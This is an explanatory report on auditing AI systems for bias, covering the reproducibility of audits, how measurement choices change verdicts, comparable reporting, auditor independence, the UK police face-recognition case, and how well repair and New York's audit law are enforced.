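Some inputs may be harder than others, just as some job applicants are weaker. Toups and colleagues calculated that this could explain the pattern if about a quarter of the inputs were around three and a half times as hard as average, values they consider extreme. For one set of faces, the services failed together more often when human labellers disagreed about the emotion, but they also failed on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed about. Difficulty is therefore probably part of the explanation.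 The researchers could not test whether shared training data or methods also contributed, because the companies disclose so little about their products.

The comparison of commercial services did not measure bias, since it did not separate the results by group. To measure it, the researchers tested two dermatology models, which were not among the commercial services, on 656 photographs of skin lesions. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their mistakes were independent. On the lightest skin, they were wrong together 1.5 points less often than expected. Two dermatologists shared mistakes even more often than the models did, but this did not vary significantly with skin tone.

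The commercial results are now too old to guide a purchase, but auditors could still use the method. They could add group labels to the common data and check whether several vendors fail the same group.

### Sharing confidential results

An auditing firm with 20 speech recognition clients may still be unable to repeat this study. Each client probably chose different recordings, groups and error measures, and a client's contract may prevent the firm from using that client's recordings to test a competitor. Hall writes that BNH.AI is "almost never allowed to discuss" its work because most of it is privileged and confidential. Hall could describe the two audits only because the client, IQT Labs, had released summaries. Some testing firms in the Singapore pilot were also reluctant to reveal their own methods.

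Shared test sets are the most direct way to make audits comparable. Auditors would test every speech product on the same recordings, with the same groups and the same rules for counting errors, as well as on the client's own data. The result is easy to interpret, and no client has to reveal customer records. But vendors will tune their products to recordings they have seen, so somebody has to keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly. A shared set also works only for products that do the same job, so it would suit speech recognition better than hiring tools built for different jobs.

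An anonymised register is cheaper. Auditors would submit each result without the client's name, along with the type of product, the groups tested, the sample sizes and any repair. This would help auditors learn about rare failures that no firm has seen more than once. The register would need a permanent code for each product, or ten audits of one tool would look like audits of ten tools. Even without a name, people in the industry may recognise a client, for example if only one company sells video interviews in Welsh.

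A trusted body, such as a regulator or a university, could see clients' names and keep them secret. It could remove duplicates, follow a product from one auditor to another and publish only totals or anonymous cases. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, includes an anonymous case. An employer used a chat-based assessment that gave candidates a green, amber or red score, but there was no evidence that the employer tracked how often candidates with red scores still got a job offer. Other employers can check for the same fault without knowing which employer had it.

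Firms that do not trust anyone with their figures can still add them up. Suppose three firms found 3, 5 and 2 biased products. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for the first and second firms, 10 for the first and third, and 25 for the second and third, the firms report

3 + 40 + 10 = 53

5 − 40 + 25 = −10

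2 − 10 − 25 = −33.

The reports add up to 10, the correct total, but none reveals a firm's own figure. However, nobody can tell whether two firms counted the same product or whether one lied.

A shared test set run by a trusted body is the best of these options for comparing vendors. An anonymised register may be enough for learning about new kinds of failure, and clients are more likely to agree to it. Auditors can ask for permission to share the results in the original contract, before the client knows whether they will be embarrassing.

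Even if auditing firms share their results with a trusted body, the combined data cover only vendors that commissioned audits. If those vendors' products are unusually fair, combining the results gives a more precise estimate of bias in unusually fair products. To estimate how common bias is in the market, the trusted body would need a list of the products on sale, a random sample from it, and either the legal power to test the sampled products or a way to buy access to them.

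## Writing reports that can be compared

Suppose one auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.86 for women, and another, testing a competing product, reports 0.77. The first product may be fairer, but the difference could also be due to chance. One auditor may have left out applicants whom the other counted, or one ratio may be based on who got interviews and the other on who scored above the median. To compare the reports, a reader needs to know whether each auditor would get the same result again, whether another auditor would get it for the same product, and whether both ratios measure the same thing.

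### Repeating an audit

Tomar's tests of bias-reduction methods also show how much an audit's result can change when the same auditor repeats it. Each audit used a fixed rule to recommend either the ordinary model or one of four bias-reduction methods. Rerunning the audit with a new random seed and sample changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding race and sex labels from the methods changed it in 37.3%. An auditor who published only the second figure would make missing labels look like a serious source of instability, even though rerunning the audit had a larger effect. However, small differences can change which of five similar methods comes out best, so a single impact ratio should vary less.

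The same model can decide some of the same records differently when the computer's arithmetic changes. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a small language model make 204,204 yes-or-no predictions about outcomes such as income and hospital readmission. Switching to faster, less precise arithmetic changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, but only about 22 changed on both. None of the fairness verdicts changed under the main tests, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

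Running a larger model in a compressed format, as companies often do to save money, made more difference. When predicting who had a job, the compressed model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The limit for passing was 5 points, so the compressed model passed and the original failed. When the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed one failed too.

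Every pass-or-fail verdict that changed in the study was so close to the limit that sampling error alone could have reversed it. Auditors should therefore worry more about confidence intervals than about arithmetic, but they still need to record the exact configuration they tested.

### How auditors' choices change the verdict

Two auditors with the same model and data can reach opposite conclusions. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) examined 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The researchers scored each version in 28 ways, varying only how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups and which part of the population they examined. The score was the largest gap between racial groups in false positive or false negative rates, from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.51% of the versions, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One version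 scored 0.638 under the researchers' standard method but 0 under another.

How an auditor groups people can easily hide a gap. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of white people, 10% of Asian people and 30% of Black people, and the last two groups are the same size. An auditor who compares white people with everyone else finds no gap, while one who compares every pair of groups finds a gap of 20 points between Asian and Black people.

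The 94.51% figure shows how far someone could move a score deliberately. Honest auditors would probably disagree by much less. Some of the 28 methods leave out small racial groups, which the researchers strongly discourage. Others include groups so small that one or two people can produce a very large gap.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) distinguish two ways to make a system look fair. One is to add or drop groups while keeping the same measure, and the other is to search for a different measure. They consider the second harder to prevent. People can also disagree about the measure in good faith. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be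 true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

A developer can also search for favourable data. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn in *D-Hacking* that a company may try many models or tests and report the one that happens to look fair. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, splitting the data into training and test sets in ten random ways. One type had an average gap between men and women of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of the others, but on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the lowest of the four.

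Chatbot test results can also depend on which model writes the questions. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, used seven language models to write provocative questions about women, with 1,000 question templates from each. They put the questions to four chatbots and counted toxic answers. Llama 3 8B clearly did worst across all the questions, but it looked like the fairest of the four on those written by Mistral 7B, a reasonable choice of question writer.

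Black and colleagues recommend registering fairness tests in advance and documenting every analysis. *One Model Many Scores* instead proposes running many reasonable analyses and publishing the full spread of results. An auditor can do both by naming one main analysis before seeing the data and then reporting how much the result changes under the other analyses. However, registration doesn't stop a client that has already tested its own product from pushing for a flattering measure before the auditor registers anything.

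### Whether two tests measure the same thing

Many clients want to know which of several products is least biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias on ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected bias. To see whether those eight ranked the models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W:

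W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)],

where m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S measures how far the models' total ranks are spread out. (To calculate S, add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total, square the differences and add them together.) W is 1 if every test gives the same order and 0 if the tests' rankings cancel out completely. The result was 0.07, while random rankings would give about 0.12 on average. One model refused to answer one of the tests, so this comparison covered nine models.

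One explanation is that each test was too short to rank such similar models. The researchers split each test's questions in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the best test scored only 0.57. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from r to a target R:

k = R × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − R)].

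A 40-question test with a reliability of 0.39 would need about 248 questions to reach 0.8.

There is some evidence that the tests measure different things, in which case making them longer would not help. Adding six weaker models, which differed more from one another, made several tests more reliable, but the tests still did not agree on a ranking. The direction of the bias also depended on the format. Models tended to favour women when choosing between equally qualified candidates, but to follow traditional stereotypes when writing freely about people in different jobs.

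The researchers used their own rebuilt versions of the tests, with only 12 to 40 questions each, so the full published versions might agree more. The study also included too few models to rule out weak agreement. Still, a buyer should not choose between two similar products because one scored slightly better on a single test.

### What every report should state

A reader can judge whether two results are comparable only if both auditors describe what they tested. The examples below are for a fictional CV-screening tool:

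| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Version 4.2, compressed model | An update can change the result |
| Setting | Advances scores of 70 or more | Another cut-off may produce a different gap |
| Population | Outside applicants for sales jobs | The tool may treat applicants for other jobs differently |
| Dates | Applications from January to June 2026 | Next year's audit might reuse the same records |
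| Data source | One employer's records, extracted by the auditor | Pooled data might describe other employers |
| Group definitions | Self-declared race, with white applicants as the comparison group | Another comparison group would change the ratio |
| Exclusions | 212 withdrawn applications, 90 of them from Black applicants | Leaving out rejected people raises a group's rate |
| Missing data | Race unknown for 1,840 applicants, 590 of whom advanced | Readers can calculate bounds |
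| Uncertainty | 450 of 1,500 Black and 1,080 of 3,000 white applicants advanced, for a ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.91) | The true ratio could be below 0.8 |
| Access | Records and scores, but not the model's internals | Readers can tell what the auditor could have missed |

Zhang and Chu want auditors to declare the acceptable technical settings, groups and tests before they start scoring. Auditors would then report variation in the verdict across those settings separately from sampling error. For chatbots, Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate result. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates based on their names, which is arguably the right response but left it without a score on that test.

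### Reporting when demographic data are incomplete

Tomar proposes nine disclosures for audits that compare ways of reducing bias when some people's race or sex is unknown:

| Disclosure | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|
| Every method the auditor could have recommended | Mistaking a change in the list for a change in the results |
| The rule for choosing among them, including how it breaks ties | Reading a recommendation without knowing its basis |
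| Methods that give identical predictions | Treating a new name for the same model as a real change |
| How often results change in reruns with complete labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
| How many people have labels and how many do not | Taking the auditor's word for the quality of the data |
| Whether some groups lack labels more often than others | Assuming that the loss affects everyone equally |
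| Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men | Missing harm behind an improvement by race or sex alone |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group and for everyone | Mistaking a general loss of accuracy for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst off, and how often that changes in reruns | Treating an unstable result as settled |

In the benchmark, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons when there were no labels. But two of the bias-reduction methods need labels to have any effect, so without them they gave exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model. When Tomar counted identical methods as one, the rate fell to 43.7%.

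Disclosing accuracy can reveal "levelling down", in which a method narrows a gap by making the model worse for everyone. One method in the benchmark reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combined group. If an auditor reported only the smaller gap, the method would look like an improvement.

Most of the disclosures need only one rerun and some extra calculations on data the auditor already has. The first three do not apply to an audit that just calculates a client's impact ratios. Tomar has not yet tested whether regulators or buyers understand reports written this way.

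### Publishing reports in a common format

A complete report is of little use if nobody can find it. After struggling to collect 116 New York audits, many of which lacked basic information, Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future laws. Under these, employers would send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all on one website. Employers would also post each audit at a standard address on their own sites and keep the old ones.

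The researchers also want reports to be machine-readable and to include the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover. The New York reports lacked version numbers, so the researchers could not tell whether a change in impact ratios from 2023 to 2024 came from a new version of the tool or from different data.

The recommendations for the audit itself are that auditors cover more groups, including people with disabilities, and get more access to the system. Auditors should also report selection rates for people whose race or sex is unknown, along with bounds on the impact ratios. They should explain how they combined data, and they should measure disparities at the cut-off scores employers use, not only at the median.

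Gerchick and colleagues would also let auditors give an overall verdict, but only under published guidelines. In one audit based entirely on test data, a dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". Their remaining recommendations are that companies say who reviewed the results and how they decide what to change, and that agencies enforce the law.

A central register would make duplicate reports easier to spot and show whether a product's results had changed. The results would still not be comparable if auditors kept using different comparison groups, so the standard format matters at least as much as the register.

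### Grading independence

Reports also need a more precise description of the auditor than "independent". In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI components the auditor shares with the product | Who could alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
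| 0 | The team that runs the product | The same model and software | The product itself, because the auditor relies on its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same software | The company or its suppliers |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the company | At most the same cloud service | Nobody, once the record has been signed and an outsider has registered it |
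| 3 | An outside firm appointed and paid by someone else | No AI components | Nobody, because secure hardware creates the record |

The scales are designed for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and can also work as auditors, but they can be adapted to bias audits. Suppose two firms each publish a "third-party audit" of a customer-service chatbot. The vendor pays the first firm (grade 2), which scores the answers with the same model and software that the chatbot uses (0) and relies on logs that the vendor could edit (1). A regulator appoints and pays the second firm (3), which uses a different company's model and software (2) and checks signed logs registered with an outside body (2). The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so the first audit gets 0 and the second gets 2.

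Shared components matter because an auditor's model may miss the same stereotypes as the chatbot. Adding more AI graders may not help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. If n graders' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent graders. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. This scale matters much less when a statistician simply counts how many men and women a tool selected.

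Using the lowest grade prevents a company from hiding weak evidence behind a well-known auditor. But because the three scales measure different things, a 2 on one is not necessarily as good as a 2 on another, so the auditor should publish all three grades. Records with a high evidence grade can still be incomplete. For example, a vendor could remove some rejected women from a log before signing and registering it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state which population the records cover and what was excluded. They have not tested whether audits with higher grades find more problems; their numerical results come from a model with assumed values.

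### Standards and accreditation

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for developing and using AI. It covers certifiers' competence and impartiality, so it helps a buyer judge the organisation that issued a certificate. But the certificate only covers how the company manages its AI, so a certified company could still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6.

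CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting a standard on managing bias to support the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, authorities presume that a company following an officially listed European standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, so its wording could have a large effect. A standard could give auditors common definitions and a list of steps. It would be harder to set one acceptable gap for products as different as exam-marking software and credit scoring, so auditors would probably still have to justify their own thresholds.

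Neither standard serves as a licence for bias auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by staff at the audit firm BABL AI, argues that auditors should have standardised training and accreditation, audit against public criteria and publish at least some of their results. In 2024 the BABL AI staff saw no consensus on how to perform an audit, although training courses had begun to appear.

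Even accredited auditors could do quite different work under the same name. The BABL AI paper describes audits in which the auditor tests the product and others in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks its evidence. The paper favors the second approach, partly because auditors may find it hard to judge their own tests impartially. That concern is reasonable, but an auditor who only checks evidence may miss a problem that the company never tested for. An audit report should make clear who ran the tests.

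Accreditation would also not prevent "opinion shopping", in which a client tries several auditors and publishes the best result. Clients would find this harder if they had to register each audit when they commissioned it.

### Uniform tests and tests for each product

Many of these problems would disappear if every auditor used the same test. The main objection is that a general test can miss the harm that matters in a particular product. Zollo and colleagues had five small language models summarise 250 invented CVs for a social work job, changing only the names and email addresses to suggest different racial groups. A standard measure of summary quality, based on how many words a summary shares with a reference version, showed almost no difference between groups. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and read summaries by Llama 2 7B, it chose white candidates for interviews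 about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic candidates.

In one pair of summaries from another model, "Diego Hernandez" got a higher quality score than "John Harris", but Hernandez's summary was shorter and less positive, and only Harris got an interview. Measures designed for the task, such as the length and tone of the summaries and whether they mentioned emotional intelligence, identified the more biased models better than the general score did. The hiring manager was simulated, so the 5% does not estimate what real recruiters would do.

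Developers can also train their products to pass a fixed test. In the study by Guey and colleagues, two well-known tests found almost no bias because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise a near-perfect score on either test, even though other tests found bias in the same models. The researchers think training has mostly removed the behaviour that the two tests' direct questions are meant to detect.

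For these reasons, a uniform test is not enough on its own, but auditors can combine a common core with tests designed for each product. For hiring tools, the core could require the same group definitions, the same rule for choosing a comparison group, and selection rates with confidence intervals. For chatbots, it could include a shared, partly secret set of questions. The auditor of a CV summariser would add tests of the summaries' length and tone, while the auditor of a bank's chatbot might check whether every group gets the same information about fees. Buyers could then compare vendors on the core results and use the additional tests to look for problems in the product they plan to use.

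## After the audit: disclosure, repair and enforcement

An auditor who finds a disparity can usually only report it. The client then has to decide whom to tell, whether to keep using the product and how to fix it. In most places no law prescribes what the client must do.

### Whom to tell and whether to stop

Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool advances 50% of white applicants and 38% of equally qualified Black applicants. If 500 Black people apply each month, about 60 miss an interview they would have got if the tool had advanced them at the same rate as white applicants. The vendor needs to know at once, because usually only the vendor can change the model. Its other customers may be running the same model, but a confidentiality clause can stop the employer and the auditor from warning them.

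Pymetrics' contract gave the company 30 days to fix a problem before its auditors could discuss it publicly. That delay is reasonable for a fault found before release. When a fault is already keeping people from getting interviews, the auditor should be free to tell a regulator immediately, and the parties have to write that into the contract before anyone knows the results.

Switching the tool off may not be fairer, since the recruiters who replace it may be just as biased. An employer without a tested alternative can suspend the tool for only the jobs that show the disparity, or have recruiters read every application that scored just below the cut-off. It should also review past decisions, because these changes help only future applicants. If the tool ran for six months before the audit, about 360 Black applicants lost an interview.

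### How the UK police findings were handled

In British police face searches, the client reversed a fix because it produced fewer leads. The Home Office commissioned tests of the Cognitec software in winter 2023 and published the results on 4 December 2025. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses internal police documents to reconstruct what happened in between. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The Home Office's own tests had already found more false positives for women than for men in 2022.

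The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. According to its documents, this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

The National Physical Laboratory's results suggest that many of the lost matches were false. When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.90 in the laboratory's test, the share of true matches that the software found fell only from 99.8% to 91.9%, whereas the police got potential matches from three-quarters fewer searches. But real search photographs are often worse than the laboratory's, so the police probably lost more true matches than the test implies. The police could have checked by counting how many of the lost candidates investigators had already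 confirmed as the right person.

In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said that the ICO had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The statement added that the ICO had asked for "urgent clarity".

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously, that trained officers review every result, and that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". *Police* (Jones, 2025), the policing minister's written answer to Parliament, states more cautiously that the new system "can be used with" no significant bias. This wording is more accurate because the new system's Idemia software also had error rates that differed between groups at some settings. Police could bring the disparity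 back if they lower the threshold to get more leads.

Jones also said that the police inspectorate would check whether training and guidance were reducing the risk, and review police use of face recognition with the Forensic Science Regulator. Inspectors can examine things the laboratory could not, such as whether officers reject false candidates. The government began consulting on a new oversight body the day it published the laboratory's report. The documents that Wilding and Boffey saw recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

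### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on the cause, so an audit that only measures a gap leaves the client guessing:

| Cause | Repair | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain too few examples of one group | Add examples and retrain | The model gets worse for another group |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of medical need | Change the objective | The new measure has its own bias |
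| One input, such as gaps in employment, lowers a group's scores | Remove it | Other inputs carry the same information |
| One group's scores cluster just below the cut-off | Move the cut-off for everyone | More unsuitable people pass |
| A chatbot's help pages exist only in English | Translate them | The translations go out of date |

Since 1991, Title VII has barred US employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, so they cannot close a gap between groups by lowering the pass mark for the disadvantaged one. The vendor can instead look for another model that predicts job performance equally well with a smaller gap.

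Sometimes the best repair is to remove the automated step. After finding that its photo-cropping software favoured white people and women, Twitter largely stopped cropping users' photographs automatically.

### Checking that the repair worked

A repair for one group can harm another. Suppose a vendor retrains a hiring tool because of its results for Black applicants, and the auditor runs the same 3,000 applications through both versions:

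| Group | Passed before | Passed after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black | 380 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Asian | 450 of 1,000 | 370 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

An auditor who re-tested only the original complaint would call this a success. Re-testing the same applications also shows who gained and who lost. If 130 Asian applicants who used to pass now fail, and 50 who used to fail now pass, McNemar's statistic is (130 − 50)²/180, or about 36, so the change is far too large to be due to chance. The auditor can then read the 130 applications to look for what they have in common. The same comparison should cover combined groups, since many of the repairs Tomar tested narrowed a gap by race or sex but widened one between combined groups.

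The re-test needs cases that the vendor did not use to make the repair. Otherwise the model may pass only because the vendor trained it on the test cases. An auditor can prepare for the re-test during the first audit by withholding half of the cases from the vendor.

Chance can also make a useless repair look effective. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.85, with selection rates of 50% and 42.5%. In audits of 100 people from each group, about one in ten will give a ratio of 0.70 or lower. If the client orders a re-test only after such a result, the second ratio will probably be higher even if the vendor has changed nothing. Running both the old and new versions on the new applicants avoids this mistake.

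Auditors should re-test the repaired version before it goes back into use, and again once enough real applicants have been through it. An auditor who needs about 320 people from each group, as in the earlier example of an 11-point gap, would have to wait eight months at an employer that gets 40 from each group a month. Each vendor update is also a reason to re-test, because a yearly audit could leave a new fault undetected for most of a year.

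### What happened after companies were named

The best early evidence that publicity leads to repairs comes from face analysis. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 on the three companies it had named, and added two competitors it had not. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | 2017 test | 2018 test |
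|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, and the two unnamed companies performed worse than any of them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that IBM released more diverse training data after the first audit.

But the comparison cannot show that the publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from even worse results. Companies also update their products for other reasons, and five companies are a very small sample. Both tests used the same photographs, so some of the gains may be specific to those photographs.

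Amazon's response strengthens the case. After the 2019 paper named it, Amazon released an updated product. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several companies' systems on photographs of celebrities. The gap in error rates between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.50 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, but 19.10 for Clarifai. The photographs were different from those used in 2019, so these figures do not measure how much Amazon improved. Still, Clarifai's result shows that the photographs were hard enough to reveal a gap.

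The same paper found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in classifying sex, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, and larger gaps in other tasks. It suggests that outside audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors measured. An auditor who returns to a product should therefore repeat the old test and add a new one.

### Compliance with New York's law

New York's law also relies on publicity, but it requires employers to publish their own audits and expects job seekers, regulators and competitors to act on them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had posted both.

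These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that it doesn't apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have withheld a finished audit, sent its notice by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these would be breaches and others would not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

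A compliance rate is almost meaningless because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. If it covers 45 of the 391, the 18 reports amount to a 40% compliance rate. If it covers 300, the rate is 6%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

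There are better grounds for suspecting that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the study's 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. (Gerchick and colleagues cite a figure of 96% above 0.8, which is slightly too low.) Yet people who work in the audit industry told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

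Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish an unfavorable audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue the employer for more than that. Wright and colleagues suggest that a legal "safe harbor", which would limit the use of a published audit against the employer, could change this incentive. It would also weaken the position of rejected applicants, who may have no other evidence.

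### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies with published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and produced many of the published ones, so it has an interest in how strictly the city reviews them.

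The 17 are possible breaches, and one company could account for several of them. They are still more informative than a count of missing reports, because these employers had published audits that officials could check.

The city had relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that it received only two during the review period. The low number is poor evidence of compliance. DLA Piper notes that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

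In June 2025, the agency's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because better complaint handling will not expose employers that hide their tools.

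### What the city has done since

The agency has become much more active, though mostly on matters other than bias audits. Sam Levine became commissioner in January 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies.

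Levine (2026), in *Remarks as Prepared*, argued against relying on disclosure to protect people from powerful companies and called for firm rules such as minimum pay. The speech was about prices and wages, but the argument applies equally to a hiring law that requires employers to publish a ratio but not to act on it. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could eventually include the hiring law.

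The New York City Council has moved more slowly. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement, but the office could not impose penalties itself.

### The law elsewhere

Most other laws on AI hiring tools prohibit discrimination or require documentation, and leave the employer to decide whether to hire an auditor.

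California's rules on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* describes them as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to these systems. They do not require a bias audit, but they make testing relevant in a lawsuit, including how recent and thorough it was and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that finds a disparity and ignores it could therefore be worse off under these rules than under New York's law. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported growing attention from state regulators in July.

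Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. The law does not require an outside audit.

New York State has written disparate impact into its own discrimination law. The employment law firm Schwartz & Perry sees this as a new way for workers to challenge hiring algorithms. The change could make the ratios that employers publish in New York City more useful to plaintiffs while federal agencies are abandoning the doctrine, but it could also give employers another reason not to publish them.

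The European Union's AI Act classes most recruitment software as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to examine their training data for bias, document the system and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has deferred them to December 2027. Even then, developers will generally be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body. European laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

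### Whether audits give cover to biased products

Critics of commissioned audits worry that companies buy them to improve their reputation and change nothing. This can happen, as with the New York audit based on random scores, which could not have led to any repair. Wright and colleagues note that companies sometimes follow reporting rules that do not bind them to look better than their competitors.

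Most of the evidence that audits lead to repairs comes from audits that the companies did not request and whose publication the researchers controlled, such as the tests of IBM's and Amazon's face software. In the British case, the client commissioned the tests and received the results privately. It adopted a stricter setting in response, but that lasted only a month. The Home Office bought the replacement algorithm before it published the findings, so the public reaction cannot explain that purchase.

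Commissioned audits may prompt more repairs than outsiders can see. *Can AI be Auditable?* points out that companies do most audits internally, so their effects are not always public. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs because of the law. That reduces the number of people a biased tool could reject, but it does not repair any tool, and the recruiters who took over do not have to publish their selection rates.

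An audit is most likely to serve as cover when the client controls publication and nobody asks what it did next. A simple safeguard would be to require a follow-up report some months after each audit, listing every disparity the auditor found, the repair made and the re-test result. A client that chose not to act would have to explain why. Without such a rule, a buyer can ask the vendor for the same information before signing a contract, and give the audit little weight if the vendor will share only the headline result.
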